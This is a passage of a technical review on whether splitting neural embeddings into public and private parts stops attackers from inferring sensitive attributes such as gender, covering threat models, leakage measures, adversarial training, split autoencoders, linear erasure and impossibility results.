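# Does separating sensitive from non-sensitive attributes in a shared representation stop private information from being recovered?

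## The question, the attackers and how leakage is measured

Many systems that work with faces, voices, text or medical records use a neural network to turn each item into a list of numbers, then store, send and compare those lists instead of the raw data. This has some appeal as a privacy measure because nobody can see a face by looking at the numbers, but they retain much of the original information, including private facts that the person never meant to share. Some designers therefore train the network to split its output into a part that is safe to release and a part that is not. The question is whether someone can still recover the private facts from the released part.

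A bank might let customers approve payments with their face. The phone photographs the customer, converts the photo into numbers and sends them to the bank's server, which compares them with the numbers it stored at enrolment. The photo never leaves the phone. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) use almost this example in *FaceLinkGen* to explain the purpose of privacy-preserving face recognition. A customer might be happy for the bank to check their identity but not want it to infer their gender from those numbers. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) also use the example of verifying identity while hiding gender to illustrate the problem in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*.

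The function on the phone is the *encoder*, and the vector it produces is the *code*. Papers also call the code a representation, embedding or latent code, or, in biometrics, a template. Gender is the *sensitive attribute* here; elsewhere it might be age, ethnicity, health or identity itself. In a split design, the code has a *public part*, which the phone sends to the server, and a *private part*, where training is supposed to collect everything about gender. The phone either keeps the private part to itself or replaces it with a neutral value. Researchers call this kind of training *disentangling*.

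Without such a measure, the bank can easily infer gender. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on ordinary face recognition codes, and it distinguished men from women with 95.8% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The recognition network had not been trained to predict gender, but its codes came to include gender information as it learned to tell people apart.

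### Who attacks, and with what

The most obvious attacker is the bank. Guo and colleagues model its server as "honest-but-curious", meaning it follows the protocol but analyzes the codes it receives. An employee with access to the data can do the same, as can an outsider who runs the app on their own phone to learn how it behaves.

A thief who copies the database gets every stored code at once. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) compares this to the theft of a password file, which password hashing is designed to withstand. A company that buys the bank, or just its data, gets the same codes legally, perhaps years later. By then there will probably be better tools for attacking the codes, which will not have changed.

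What these attackers have besides the code matters more than who they are. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on protected face codes that needs only one intercepted code, black-box access to the protection method, and a fairly small set of face images with known gender. Black-box access means that attackers can run the method without seeing inside it. When they can choose the inputs, this is called *query access*. The labelled images are an *auxiliary dataset*, and such images are public and plentiful.

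Guo and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that security should rest on a secret key and never on a secret algorithm. A defender should therefore assume that the attacker knows how the protection works. The biometrics standard ISO/IEC 30136 makes the same assumption in its "full-disclosure" model, which *From Classification to Consistent Templates* (2026) adopts. In this model, the attacker knows the published method and may also hold stolen records. This is a serious problem for a split code, because an ordinary split has no key and anyone who has the app has the encoder.

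Hiding the encoder gives weak protection. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes how an outsider can identify a text search system's encoder using only the system's public interface. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) points to two inversion methods that extract text from codes even when the encoder runs only on the user's machine.

Speech researchers grade attackers by this kind of knowledge. In *Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers* (2019), which concerns software that disguises a speaker's voice, the "ignorant" attacker does not know that the voice was disguised. The "semi-informed" attacker knows the method and the rule for choosing a substitute voice, and the "informed" attacker also knows which voices were chosen. Attackers who disguised the comparison recordings but did not retrain the recogniser on disguised speech made far more errors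 than those who did both, although retraining requires only public data. A defender who tested only against attackers who did not retrain would have overestimated the protection.

### The basic attack

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, set out the standard procedure. Applied to the bank, it runs as follows.

1. The attacker collects face images $x$ with known gender $s$. They need not come from the bank's customers or from the data that trained the encoder.
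2. The attacker runs each image through the encoder $E$, keeps the part that the phone would release, and so obtains pairs $(E(x), s)$.
3. On these pairs the attacker trains a classifier that takes a code and returns a gender.
4. The attacker feeds in the customer's code $z^*$ and reads off the prediction.

The attacker can do all of this without the customer's photograph or knowledge of the encoder's internals. Step 3 does not need a trained classifier either. Osorio-Roig and colleagues compared the intercepted code with their own protected codes and inferred the gender from the closest matches.

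No split can protect the gender of a customer who is already in the attacker's labelled set. Each person has one recorded gender in such a dataset, and the code must identify people for the bank to use it. The attacker can therefore match the code to the customer and look up the gender. For this reason, Öztürk and colleagues test their attackers only on people outside the labelled set, and they state that removing an attribute protects only people the attacker has not seen before. A bank with the customer's passport details on file has no use for the attack, but the thief and the buyer might.

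*Attribute inference* means predicting a fact about the person from the code. *Reconstruction* means rebuilding the photograph, or a close likeness, from the code. A good reconstruction usually reveals the attributes too, since anyone can look at the rebuilt face. But a code can reveal an attribute without making reconstruction possible. For example, if an encoder outputs a single bit, 0 for men and 1 for women, the bit discloses gender completely, but nobody could rebuild a face from it because billions of faces share each value.

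Measuring how well an attacker can reconstruct the original input does not show how well they can infer a sensitive attribute, or vice versa. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) reports that an inversion attack on a commercial text encoder recovered 47.4% of a selected set of health-related instructions, apart from small differences in formatting. The study did not measure how often an attacker could infer a sensitive attribute without recovering the wording. ISO/IEC 24745, as quoted in *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems* (2023), requires more than resistance to reconstruction. A protected template must not help anyone determine any information about the original sample, and gender counts as such information.

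### When a correct guess counts as leakage

Suppose 80% of the bank's customers are men. An attacker who reports 80% accuracy has not shown that the code helps, because always answering "man" does equally well. *Leakage* is how much better an attacker does with the code than without it, so every accuracy figure should appear beside the accuracy of the *majority guess*.

Two results from Song and Shmatikov show that an attack's accuracy can mislead unless it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. In one task, the attacker had to say whether two cropped heads came from the same photograph, using codes from an encoder trained to hide that information. The attack was right 69.96% of the time, and the majority guess was right 68.50% of the time. In another task, the attacker had to identify the person in a picture, out of 500 people, from the unprotected code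 of a network trained only to recognise gender. The attack was right only 33.65% of the time, but this was by far the more serious leak because the majority guess was right just 1.42% of the time.

Stadler and colleagues turn this comparison into a formula. Leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the attacker's success rate divided by the success rate of the majority guess:

$$\log_2 \frac{\Pr[\text{correct guess with the code}]}{\Pr[\text{correct guess without it}]}$$

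Going from 50% to 100% gives one bit, and staying at 80% gives zero. The head-matching attack scores about 0.03 bits and the naming attack about 4.6.

Even with the right baseline, accuracy can fail to reveal a leak. For example, a dataset might have 900 customers and a public part that takes only two values, A and B.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Code B | 180 | 120 | 300 |
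| All customers | 720 | 180 | 900 |

Without the code, the best guess is "man", which is right for 720 of the 900 customers. With the code, the best guess is "man" for both A and B, so it is still right 720 times, and leakage is zero by the formula above. But the code does carry information about gender, because a customer with code B is twice as likely to be a woman as a customer picked at random (40% against 20%). *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) gives the general condition for this. If one value has a probability of at least one half whatever the code is, the best guess never changes, even if the code and the attribute depend on each other.

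*Balanced accuracy* detects this case. It is the average of the share of men and the share of women whom the attacker classifies correctly. An attacker who always answers "man" gets all of the men and none of the women right, so its balanced accuracy is 50% whatever the proportion of men in the population. An attacker who answers "woman" for code B gets 75% of the men and 67% of the women right, a balanced accuracy of about 71%. Its plain accuracy is 73%, which is below that of the majority guess. Lopsided data are normal. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) report in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* that men make up 78% of LFW, a widely used set of face photographs, and 81% of COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records.

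With four classes, chance is 25%. Öztürk and colleagues count scores up to 52.5% for gender, or 27.5% for four ethnic groups, as near chance, because they report the best of several attackers' noisy scores, which will be slightly high by luck.

When the hidden attribute is identity, as in voice anonymisation, the usual measure is the *equal error rate* (EER). The attacker's matcher scores how alike two recordings are and labels them "same speaker" if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false rejections. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal, and an EER of 50% means the matcher does no better than chance. A higher EER therefore means better protection in the VoicePrivacy competition, described in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026). Papers on face codes also use the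 EER to show that the bank can still recognise its customers, and for that purpose a lower value is better.

*Mutual information* does not depend on a particular attacker. It measures how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the attribute, and it is zero only if the two are independent. In the table it is about 0.09 bits, out of 0.72 bits of initial uncertainty about gender. But equal amounts of mutual information can carry very different risks. Issa and colleagues repeat an example, worked out here for a secret key of 128 random bits. One device prints the whole key one time in eight and otherwise almost nothing. Another always prints the first 17 bits. The mutual information is nearly the same, 16.2 bits for the first device and 17 for the second. An observer of the first device learns the entire key with probability at least 1/8, while an observer of the second has one chance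 in $2^{111}$ of guessing it.

Nobody can compute mutual information exactly for a realistic face encoder. Öztürk and colleagues show that the initial uncertainty about the attribute, minus the attacker's average logarithmic loss (a penalty for confident wrong predictions), can never exceed the true mutual information. Any attack therefore gives a lower bound on the leakage, but never an upper bound.

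### What the attacker knew already

Guessing the majority value is the crudest attack possible without the code. The bank also knows the customer's first name, which is usually enough to infer their gender. *Imputation* means filling in a missing fact from population frequencies or other known facts. The fair baseline is the best imputation the particular attacker can make without the code.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested how much an attacker's prior knowledge matters. They studied leaks from a trained model about the people in its training data, rather than leaks from a shared code, but leakage can be measured the same way in both cases. Using Texas hospital records, the attacker had to pick out 100 patients likely to be Hispanic, a group that made up about 28% of the data. With 5,000 similar records to learn from and no access to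 the model, the attacker got 62% of the picks right. Full access to the model's internals raised that only to 64%. With 50 records, the attacker got 24% right without the model and 50% with it. The same model leaked much more to the attacker who had less data, so a leakage figure depends on the attacker as well as the code.

Average accuracy can also hide severe leakage about a few people. Suppose a code reveals the gender of one customer in a hundred with certainty and nothing about the rest, half of whom are women. An attacker's average accuracy rises only from 50% to 50.5%, which is still "near chance". Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, built an extreme case for attacks that try to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. Their mock defence fully exposes one chosen person, yet it passes the usual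 tests if the dataset is large enough.

### Two different claims

An attacker that scores above chance proves that the attribute is in the code. A developer who attacks the public part and stays at 50% can conclude only that the attackers they tried failed, because a better attacker might succeed.

Stronger attacks have recovered more than a defence's original tests reported often enough to make this the default expectation. Two face protection schemes, PartialFace and MinusFace, had reported resistance to reconstruction. Guo and colleagues attacked them with the same general type of network, but added a normalisation layer and used a better training algorithm. A commercial face matcher then accepted more than 99% of the rebuilt faces. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found the same pattern in attempts to recover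 training faces from a classifier. Changing only the attack's loss function and learning rate raised its success against one leading defence from 10.5% to 69.2%. Aerni and colleagues re-examined five defences in their own setting and concluded that the original tests had understated leakage by a factor of ten.

The stronger claim needs a mathematical argument that covers every possible attacker. Differential privacy and computed certificates are attempts at one, each under its own assumptions. The argument must also address whether the sensitive attribute can be recovered, not just whether the whole input can be. Samuelson (2026), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, a paper from a company presenting its own product, asserts that rebuilding the input from its compressed codes is "logically impossible", even for an idealised attacker. Even if that is true, the codes could still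 reveal a sensitive attribute, since the input also can't be rebuilt from a one-bit code that records only the customer's gender.

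## How a code is split into public and private parts

A perfect split would make the public part statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. For example, the public codes of men and women would follow the same distribution, and an attacker could guess the attribute no better with the code than without it. Designers can't check this directly on a code of several hundred numbers, because comparing two distributions in that many dimensions takes an impossible amount of data. They instead train for something they can compute, such as making one particular classifier fail or making certain averages equal. A method can fully achieve that goal while the attribute stays in the code.

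Suppose a public part has just two numbers, $u$ and $v$, each either 1 or −1. The two numbers are always equal for men and always have opposite signs for women.

| | Possible codes, equally likely | Average of $u$ | Average of $v$ | $u \times v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | always 1 |
| Women | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | always −1 |

Neither $u$ nor $v$ alone helps an attacker, because each equals 1 for half of the men and half of the women. But an attacker who multiplies them gets everyone's gender right. Several of the methods below would leave this code unchanged.

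### Early proposals to share the public part

In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) trained networks to hide gender in census records and remove surnames from face photographs. They thought strict guarantees such as differential privacy were not always necessary, and that a looser notion of privacy would distort the data less and allow more accurate analysis. They also pointed out that it is often hard to specify what private information a record must not reveal, or to know whether the private information is tied to other measurements. A network that learns from examples what to remove does not need this to be specified.

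Later proposals sent the public part to other people. *Distribution Discrepancy Maximization for Image Privacy Preserving* (2018) splits an image's features into public ones, which are sent unencrypted, and private ones, which are encrypted. The private part should be as small as possible, to limit the amount of encryption. A recipient with the correct private features can rebuild the image, while combining the public features with false private ones is supposed to produce an unrecognisable picture.

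*Privacy-preserving Voice Analysis via Disentangled Representations* (Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle, 2020) proposes a filter that processes voice assistant recordings before they go to the cloud. Someone who asks an assistant to play a song agrees to speech recognition but may not agree to an analysis of their mood or health. The filter has three settings. "High" keeps what was said and hides the speaker, "moderate" also keeps the speaker's identity but filters out traits such as emotion, and "low" sends the raw recording. The user can choose one setting for a doctor and another for an advertiser. In the experiments, attackers' accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing, while accuracy on the permitted tasks stayed above 99%.

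*OCTOPUS* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which many devices contribute images or speech to a central server that trains several models. Federated learning, the usual alternative, keeps the data on the devices but exchanges model updates over many rounds. In OCTOPUS, each device instead sends compact public codes, without encryption or added noise. This uses far fewer resources, and the server can reuse the codes for unplanned tasks.

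Both speech systems use *vector quantisation*. The encoder turns a short stretch of sound into a vector, then replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, the *codebook*. The same sound from two speakers should map to the same entry. OCTOPUS releases the entries as the public part and treats the average difference between the original vectors and their entries as the private part. Before quantisation, *instance normalisation* subtracts each channel's average over the recording and divides by its standard deviation, because these statistics largely reflect the speaker's style.

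Neither step uses a classifier for the speaker's identity, and the training loss doesn't measure how much information about the speaker remains. Privacy relies on the assumption that the choice of codebook entry depends on the sound and not on the speaker. Wang and colleagues tested this afterwards by training a classifier to identify the speaker from the public codes. They treated its average logarithmic loss as the remaining uncertainty about the speaker. A weak classifier makes the codes look safer than they are, as in any test that relies on an attack.

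### Adversarial training

Most other methods use the sensitive attribute directly during training. In adversarial training, the designer adds a classifier, the *training adversary*, that learns to predict the attribute from the code while the encoder learns to make it fail. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, write the objective as

$$\min_{E,M}\ \max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma \log q_D(s\mid h) - \log q_M(y\mid h)\big]$$

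Here $h$ is the code from the encoder $E$, and $y$ is what the code should help predict, such as a credit rating. The predictor $M$ assigns probability $q_M(y\mid h)$ to the correct value of $y$, and the training adversary $D$ assigns probability $q_D(s\mid h)$ to the true value of the sensitive attribute $s$. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much hiding $s$ matters compared with predicting $y$.

One round of training can go like this:

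1. The encoder turns a batch of inputs into codes.
2. The training procedure adjusts the adversary so that it predicts $s$ better from those codes.
3. It then adjusts the encoder and the predictor so that the predictor does better and the adversary does worse.

Edwards and Storkey note that without a task term, an encoder that gives everyone the same code would solve the problem, so they add a term for predicting $y$, reconstructing the input, or both.

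The two adjustments can also happen at once. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced the *gradient reversal layer* for a different purpose, which was to make a classifier trained on one kind of image, such as synthetic pictures, work on another. Neural networks learn by passing a gradient backwards through their layers, which tells each layer how to change its weights to reduce the error. The reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. On the forward pass it does nothing. On the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$, so the encoder's weights $\theta$ change by

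$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_s}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the step size, $L_y$ is the task error and $L_s$ is the adversary's error. The adversary's own weights still change to reduce $L_s$, but the minus sign makes the encoder's weights change to increase it.

Xie and colleagues show that, in theory, if the adversary is always the best possible one, the encoder minimises $-\gamma H(s\mid h) + H(y\mid h)$, where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains once the code $h$ is known. The encoder is therefore rewarded for raising the true uncertainty about $s$ and lowering it for $y$. If $s$ is unrelated to $y$, as a photograph's lighting is to the identity of the person in it, both terms can reach their best values together. If $s$ and $y$ are related, the terms compete and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them.

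That proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and enough training time. Edwards and Storkey admit that the adversary cannot realistically reach its optimum at each step, so they alternate single updates and offer no guarantee that the process converges. The adversary must also be neither too good, which gives the encoder only weak gradients, nor too poor, which gives it uninformative ones. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) proposes a more stable training procedure but warns that a strong opponent may still recover what a weak training adversary missed.

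The two-number code is an extreme case. If the training adversary is a logistic regression, which only adds up weighted coordinates, it can do no better than predict 50% for everyone, so the encoder gets no signal to change. An adversary with a hidden layer could learn the product $u \times v$, but it will miss other patterns.

The encoder also changes while the adversary is training. Öztürk and colleagues point out that the attribute can move into directions that the current adversary no longer uses. They therefore keep codes from earlier steps and train the adversary on those as well, so that it continues to detect the attribute in directions the encoder used before.

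#### Maximising the adversary's uncertainty

The objective above penalises the adversary's confidence in the *correct* answer, which is not quite the same as penalising information about the private attribute. An adversary that gives 99% probability to the wrong gender for every customer scores very badly, but anyone who reverses its answers gets nearly every customer right. Fully retraining the adversary would correct this, but training may stop before that happens.

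*Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) gives an example with three classes, where class 1 is correct. One adversary assigns the classes probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5, and another assigns 0.33 to each. The standard objective rates the two codes as equally good because both adversaries assign the correct class the same probability. But the first adversary still assigns class 3 about three times the probability of class 2, so only the second has learned nothing about the class.

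The remedy is to train the encoder to maximise the entropy of the adversary's prediction, which brings it as close as possible to the uniform distribution. The adversary still learns as usual. Computing entropy does not require the correct label, so the encoder can also learn from items without a sensitive label, though the adversary still needs some labelled items.

However, the entropy term still measures the uncertainty of only one classifier. Öztürk and colleagues prove that it equals the mutual information between code and attribute, up to a constant, if the classifier outputs the true probabilities, but during training the classifier only approximates them. In one variant of their method, the training classifier performed close to chance while a separately trained attacker did clearly better than chance. An encoder can also raise the entropy by squeezing all codes into a region so small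 that the classifier cannot tell them apart, although an attacker could rescale them. To prevent this, the method standardises the codes before passing them to the classifier.

### Information penalties

It would be better to penalise the information itself, without relying on an adversary. Song and Shmatikov summarise this approach as

$$\max\ I(z,y) - \beta I(z,x) - \lambda I(z,s)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $z$ is the code, $x$ is the input, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are weights. The code should retain information about the task $y$, discard other detail about the input, and carry as little as possible about $s$. The last term would catch the two-number code immediately, since for equal numbers of men and women $I(z,s)$ is one full bit, the most it can be.

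Since nobody can calculate $I(z,s)$ for a realistic encoder, the training procedure replaces it with a bound that it can calculate. The code depends on gender only through the photograph, so

$$I(z,s) = I(z,x) - I(z,x\mid s)$$

In words, the code's information about gender is all its information about the photograph, minus the information that is still new to someone who already knows the gender. The first term is the average distance between the distribution of codes for one photograph and the distribution for all photographs, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). For the second term, a decoder tries to rebuild the photograph from the code and the gender label together. This gives

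$$I(z,s) \le \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,q(z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\log p(x\mid z,s) - H(x\mid s)$$

The last term is the natural variety of photographs within each gender, which the encoder cannot affect. Training drops it and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\log p(y\mid z) - (\beta+\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,q(z)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\log p(x\mid z,s)$$

(Song and Shmatikov print a minus sign before the final term, but that would reward poor reconstructions.)

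The decoder receives the gender label separately, without a KL penalty. The KL term penalizes all information in the code, so storing gender there would increase the penalty without improving reconstruction.

A defender wants an upper limit on leakage, but this one does not give a usable number. Nobody knows $H(x\mid s)$ for photographs of faces, so nobody can tell whether the bound is near zero. Training can also lower the bound just by improving the decoder, without removing any gender information from the code. Because the objective is a weighted sum, a code that is better at the task or at reconstruction can score higher even if it leaks more. When Song and Shmatikov increased $\lambda$ on three datasets, the network stopped learning its main task while their attacker did as well as before. They attribute this to the reconstruction term dominating the others.

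*Privacy-Aware Joint Source-Channel Coding for image transmission based on Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2023) applies a related objective to images sent over a radio link that others can intercept. The transmitter separates public from private information and sends only the public part, so the system doesn't have to be retrained for eavesdroppers with better or worse reception.

### Split autoencoders

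An *autoencoder* is an encoder paired with a decoder that rebuilds the encoder's input from the code. A split autoencoder produces two codes and rebuilds the input from both, so information that training removes from one code can be kept in the other.

*Learning privacy-enhancing face representations through feature disentanglement* (Bortolato, Ivanovska and colleagues, 2020) presents PFRNet, the standard example for faces. PFRNet takes an ordinary face recognition code of 512 numbers. One encoder turns it into a public part of 496 numbers, $z_{\text{ind}}$, which should contain information about identity but not gender. A second encoder produces a private part of 16 numbers, $z_{\text{dep}}$, which should contain the information about gender. A decoder rebuilds the original code from both parts. If the split worked perfectly, a face recognition system could store $z_{\text{ind}}$ without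 revealing gender.

The training loss has three kinds of term. The first is the reconstruction error. The second makes the public parts of women and men alike by comparing their *moments*:

$$L_\alpha = \big\|\,\langle z_{\text{ind}}^{\alpha}\rangle_{f} - \langle z_{\text{ind}}^{\alpha}\rangle_{m}\big\|$$

The training procedure computes this by raising every coordinate to the power $\alpha$, averaging the results over a batch of women and over a batch of men, and taking the distance between the two averages. With $\alpha = 1$ it compares means, and with $\alpha = 2$ it compares mean squares. The third kind of term does the reverse for the private part, and is close to 1 when the two groups' moments agree and falls towards 0 as they differ more.

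Bortolato and colleagues used only $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, so a public part can reach zero loss if each coordinate has the same mean and variance for women as for men. The groups can still differ in many other ways. For example, one group's values might be skewed to the left and the other's to the right. Higher powers would detect that difference, but not the one in the two-number code. In that code, $u$ and $v$ each have the same distribution in both groups, so every power gives the same average. PFRNet takes powers of single coordinates and never multiplies different coordinates together, so it cannot detect a pattern that exists only in their combination.

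Encoding gender in the private part does not remove it from the public part. If the public part contains no gender information, the private part must contain all of it, or the decoder could not rebuild the input. But both parts can also carry a copy, and training them to reconstruct the input together may even help keep the copy in the public part. *Unsupervised discovery of the shared and private geometry in multi-view data* (2024) describes this problem for data recorded in two ways at once, where "private" means specific to one of the recordings. If such information leaks into the shared code, training for good reconstruction can encourage it to stay there, because everything in the code helps rebuild the input.

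TEMPER, the method of Öztürk and colleagues, keeps the two codes, but its training maximises the entropy of an attribute classifier instead of matching moments. Its public part is a linear map of the face code to fewer numbers. The map starts from *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which the codes vary most, because those directions already distinguish people fairly well. The classifier has two heads, one linear and one with hidden layers, and the second could detect a product such as $u \times v$.

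Entropy would be highest if everyone had the same code. To prevent this, a further term keeps the similarity between two photographs of the same person close to what it was in the original codes. After training, the system keeps only the linear map and discards the second encoder, the decoder and the classifier.

Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, split images in a similar way but use four classifiers. One predicts the task from the public part, and another predicts the sensitive attribute from the private part. The other two predict the task from the private part and the sensitive attribute from the public part, and the encoder learns to make their predictions uncertain.

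When the attribute to hide is identity, with thousands of possible values, Klein and Nabi use a measure they call *focal entropy*. It gives more weight to confusion with the people who most resemble the person in the picture, whereas ordinary entropy treats confusion with any other person as equally good. This makes it harder for training to succeed by blurring only the easy distinctions, but the measure still depends on a classifier that learns alongside the encoder.

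### Linear erasure

A faster approach leaves the encoder alone and deletes directions from its finished codes. A linear classifier predicts gender from a weighted sum of the coordinates, $w \cdot x$. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains such a classifier and removes the part of every code that lies along $w$:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

Every code is now zero along $w$, so the classifier can no longer distinguish between them. Another linear classifier may still predict gender from the remaining directions, so INLP trains a new one on the new codes and repeats the procedure. Öztürk and colleagues ran INLP for up to 20 rounds.

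LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) changes the codes in a single step, using a formula instead of a training loop. For two groups, such as men and women, it first rescales the space so that the codes vary equally in all directions. It then removes the direction that joins the two groups' average codes and undoes the rescaling. This gives both groups the same average code with the smallest possible change to the codes.

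Giving both groups the same average code is enough to stop a linear classifier trained in the usual way from telling them apart. The usual losses are convex, so replacing every code in a group with the group's average never raises a linear classifier's loss. If the averages are equal, this replacement gives everyone the same code, and the classifier can do no better than ignore it.

The two-number code already has equal averages, so LEACE would not change it, and INLP's first classifier would find nothing to remove. Multiplying $u$ by $v$ would still give everyone's gender. Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee covers the training loss, not the number of correct answers. A line drawn by hand to separate (1, 1) from the other three codes, with (1, 1) labelled "man" and the rest "woman", would be right 75% of the time. Öztürk and colleagues found that a nonlinear attacker predicted gender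 from real faces about as well after LEACE as before.

Their comparison also includes several methods that combine or vary these ideas:

| Method | Change to the face code | Goal of the method |
|---|---|---|
| IVE | Deletes coordinates | Remove the coordinates that a set of decision trees finds most useful for predicting the attribute |
| Multi-IVE | Deletes principal components | The same, for several attributes at once |
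| SensitiveNets | Applies a stack of linear layers | Keep people distinguishable while driving an attribute detector to a fixed answer |
| PASS | Applies one layer | Defeat several adversaries, retrained one at a time so that the others still penalise old hiding places |
| DVPF | Encodes and decodes with random sampling | Trade information about the face against information about the attribute, using computable bounds |
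| FaRM | Applies a four-layer network | Spread out the codes within each group, without an adversary |
| PE-MIU | Shuffles blocks of coordinates and realigns them for comparison | None: it has no training and uses no attribute labels |

### Splitting without labels

Most of these methods need examples with known gender. Collecting such labels is costly and is itself a privacy problem. An encoder that could discover the separate factors behind the data without labels would avoid this, but Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible in general.

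Suppose that two independent factors determine every voice recording. Let $z_1$ be a health measure that the speaker wants to hide and $z_2$ be the speed of speech. Both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees to get two new factors:

$$w_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new factors also each have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is $\tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0$, so they are independent because they are jointly normal. On a scatter plot with one point per person, the points form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation.

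Anyone who knows $w_1$ and $w_2$ can turn the axes back and produce the same recordings with the same probabilities. The data can therefore be fully explained in two ways, with either health and speed or two mixtures of them as the independent factors. No number of recordings can show which explanation is right, because both predict the same recordings.

An encoder that learns the mixtures meets every requirement an unsupervised method can impose, because its two parts are independent of each other and together explain the data completely. But $w_2$ has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, with the health measure. If the designer releases $w_2$ as the public part, an attacker who sees only $w_2$ can predict whether the speaker's health measure is above or below average with 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. So even perfect independence between the public and private parts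 does not make the public part independent of the sensitive attribute.

The theorem extends this to two or more independent factors, and to distributions that are not round. Any such set of factors has infinitely many one-to-one transformations that mix every factor into every new coordinate and leave the overall distribution unchanged. One way to construct such a transformation is to stretch each factor's scale so that it follows a normal distribution, rotate the result, and then undo the stretching.

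The result does not rule out success on a particular kind of data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), by the same researchers, explains that real data may have structure that makes some explanations more natural than others. A method can exploit that structure if its designer makes the right assumptions about both the model and the data.

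The speech systems above split the code by assuming that a speaker's style stays steady across a recording while the sounds change quickly. This assumption is reasonable, but it limits what the split can remove, because a trait that affects only certain sounds, such as an accent, could remain in the public part.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models using six unsupervised methods on seven datasets of simple images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors that vary in the images. The rest came from settings and random starting points, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. But newer privacy methods, such as TEMPER and Klein and Nabi's method, use labels for the attribute they hide.

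### What labels repair

Labels resolve the ambiguity in the voice example. If the designer knows the health measure of even some speakers, they can see that $w_1$ and $w_2$ both vary with it and that only one direction, $z_2$, does not, so $z_2$ is the one to release. Labels also let the designer test the result, because training an attacker requires known answers.

A label helps separate only the attribute it describes. Song and Shmatikov observe that every censoring method they knew of needs a list of attributes to hide and training data in which those attributes appear. PFRNet, a split autoencoder, must rebuild the whole face code from its two parts, and training for gender pushes only gender towards the private part. Age and ethnicity may well stay in the public part, because rebuilding the code requires them and nothing in the loss moves them.

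A code can reveal even an attribute that never varied in the training data. Song and Shmatikov trained networks to recognise gender, each on faces of a single race, so a penalty on race could not have had any effect. An attacker could still infer the race of new people from the networks' codes with about 61% to 62% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common race. That was almost as accurate as with a network trained on all races.

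## Theory: when a useful code can hide an attribute

A public part that is statistically independent of the sensitive attribute is the only kind that defeats every attacker. Let $Z$ be everything the phone releases and $S$ be the attribute. Independence means

$$\Pr[Z=z\mid S=s]=\Pr[Z=z]\quad\text{for every code } z \text{ and every attribute value } s.$$

An attacker computes a guess from $Z$, so if $Z$ is independent of $S$, the guess is too. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2019) proves that no attacker then has any advantage, however powerful the classifier. Conversely, if some codes are more common among women than among men, an attacker who answers "woman" whenever one of those codes appears will beat chance.

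When the attribute has two values, there is a formula for how far the best attacker can beat chance. This attacker works out how likely the observed code is in each group and picks the group where it is likelier. As Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, a paper on fair representations, explain, the balanced accuracy is then

$$\frac12+\frac12\,d_{TV}(P_0,P_1),\qquad d_{TV}(P_0,P_1)=\frac12\sum_z\big|P_0(z)-P_1(z)\big|$$

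where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the distributions of codes in the two groups. The *total variation distance* $d_{TV}$ is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no code in common.

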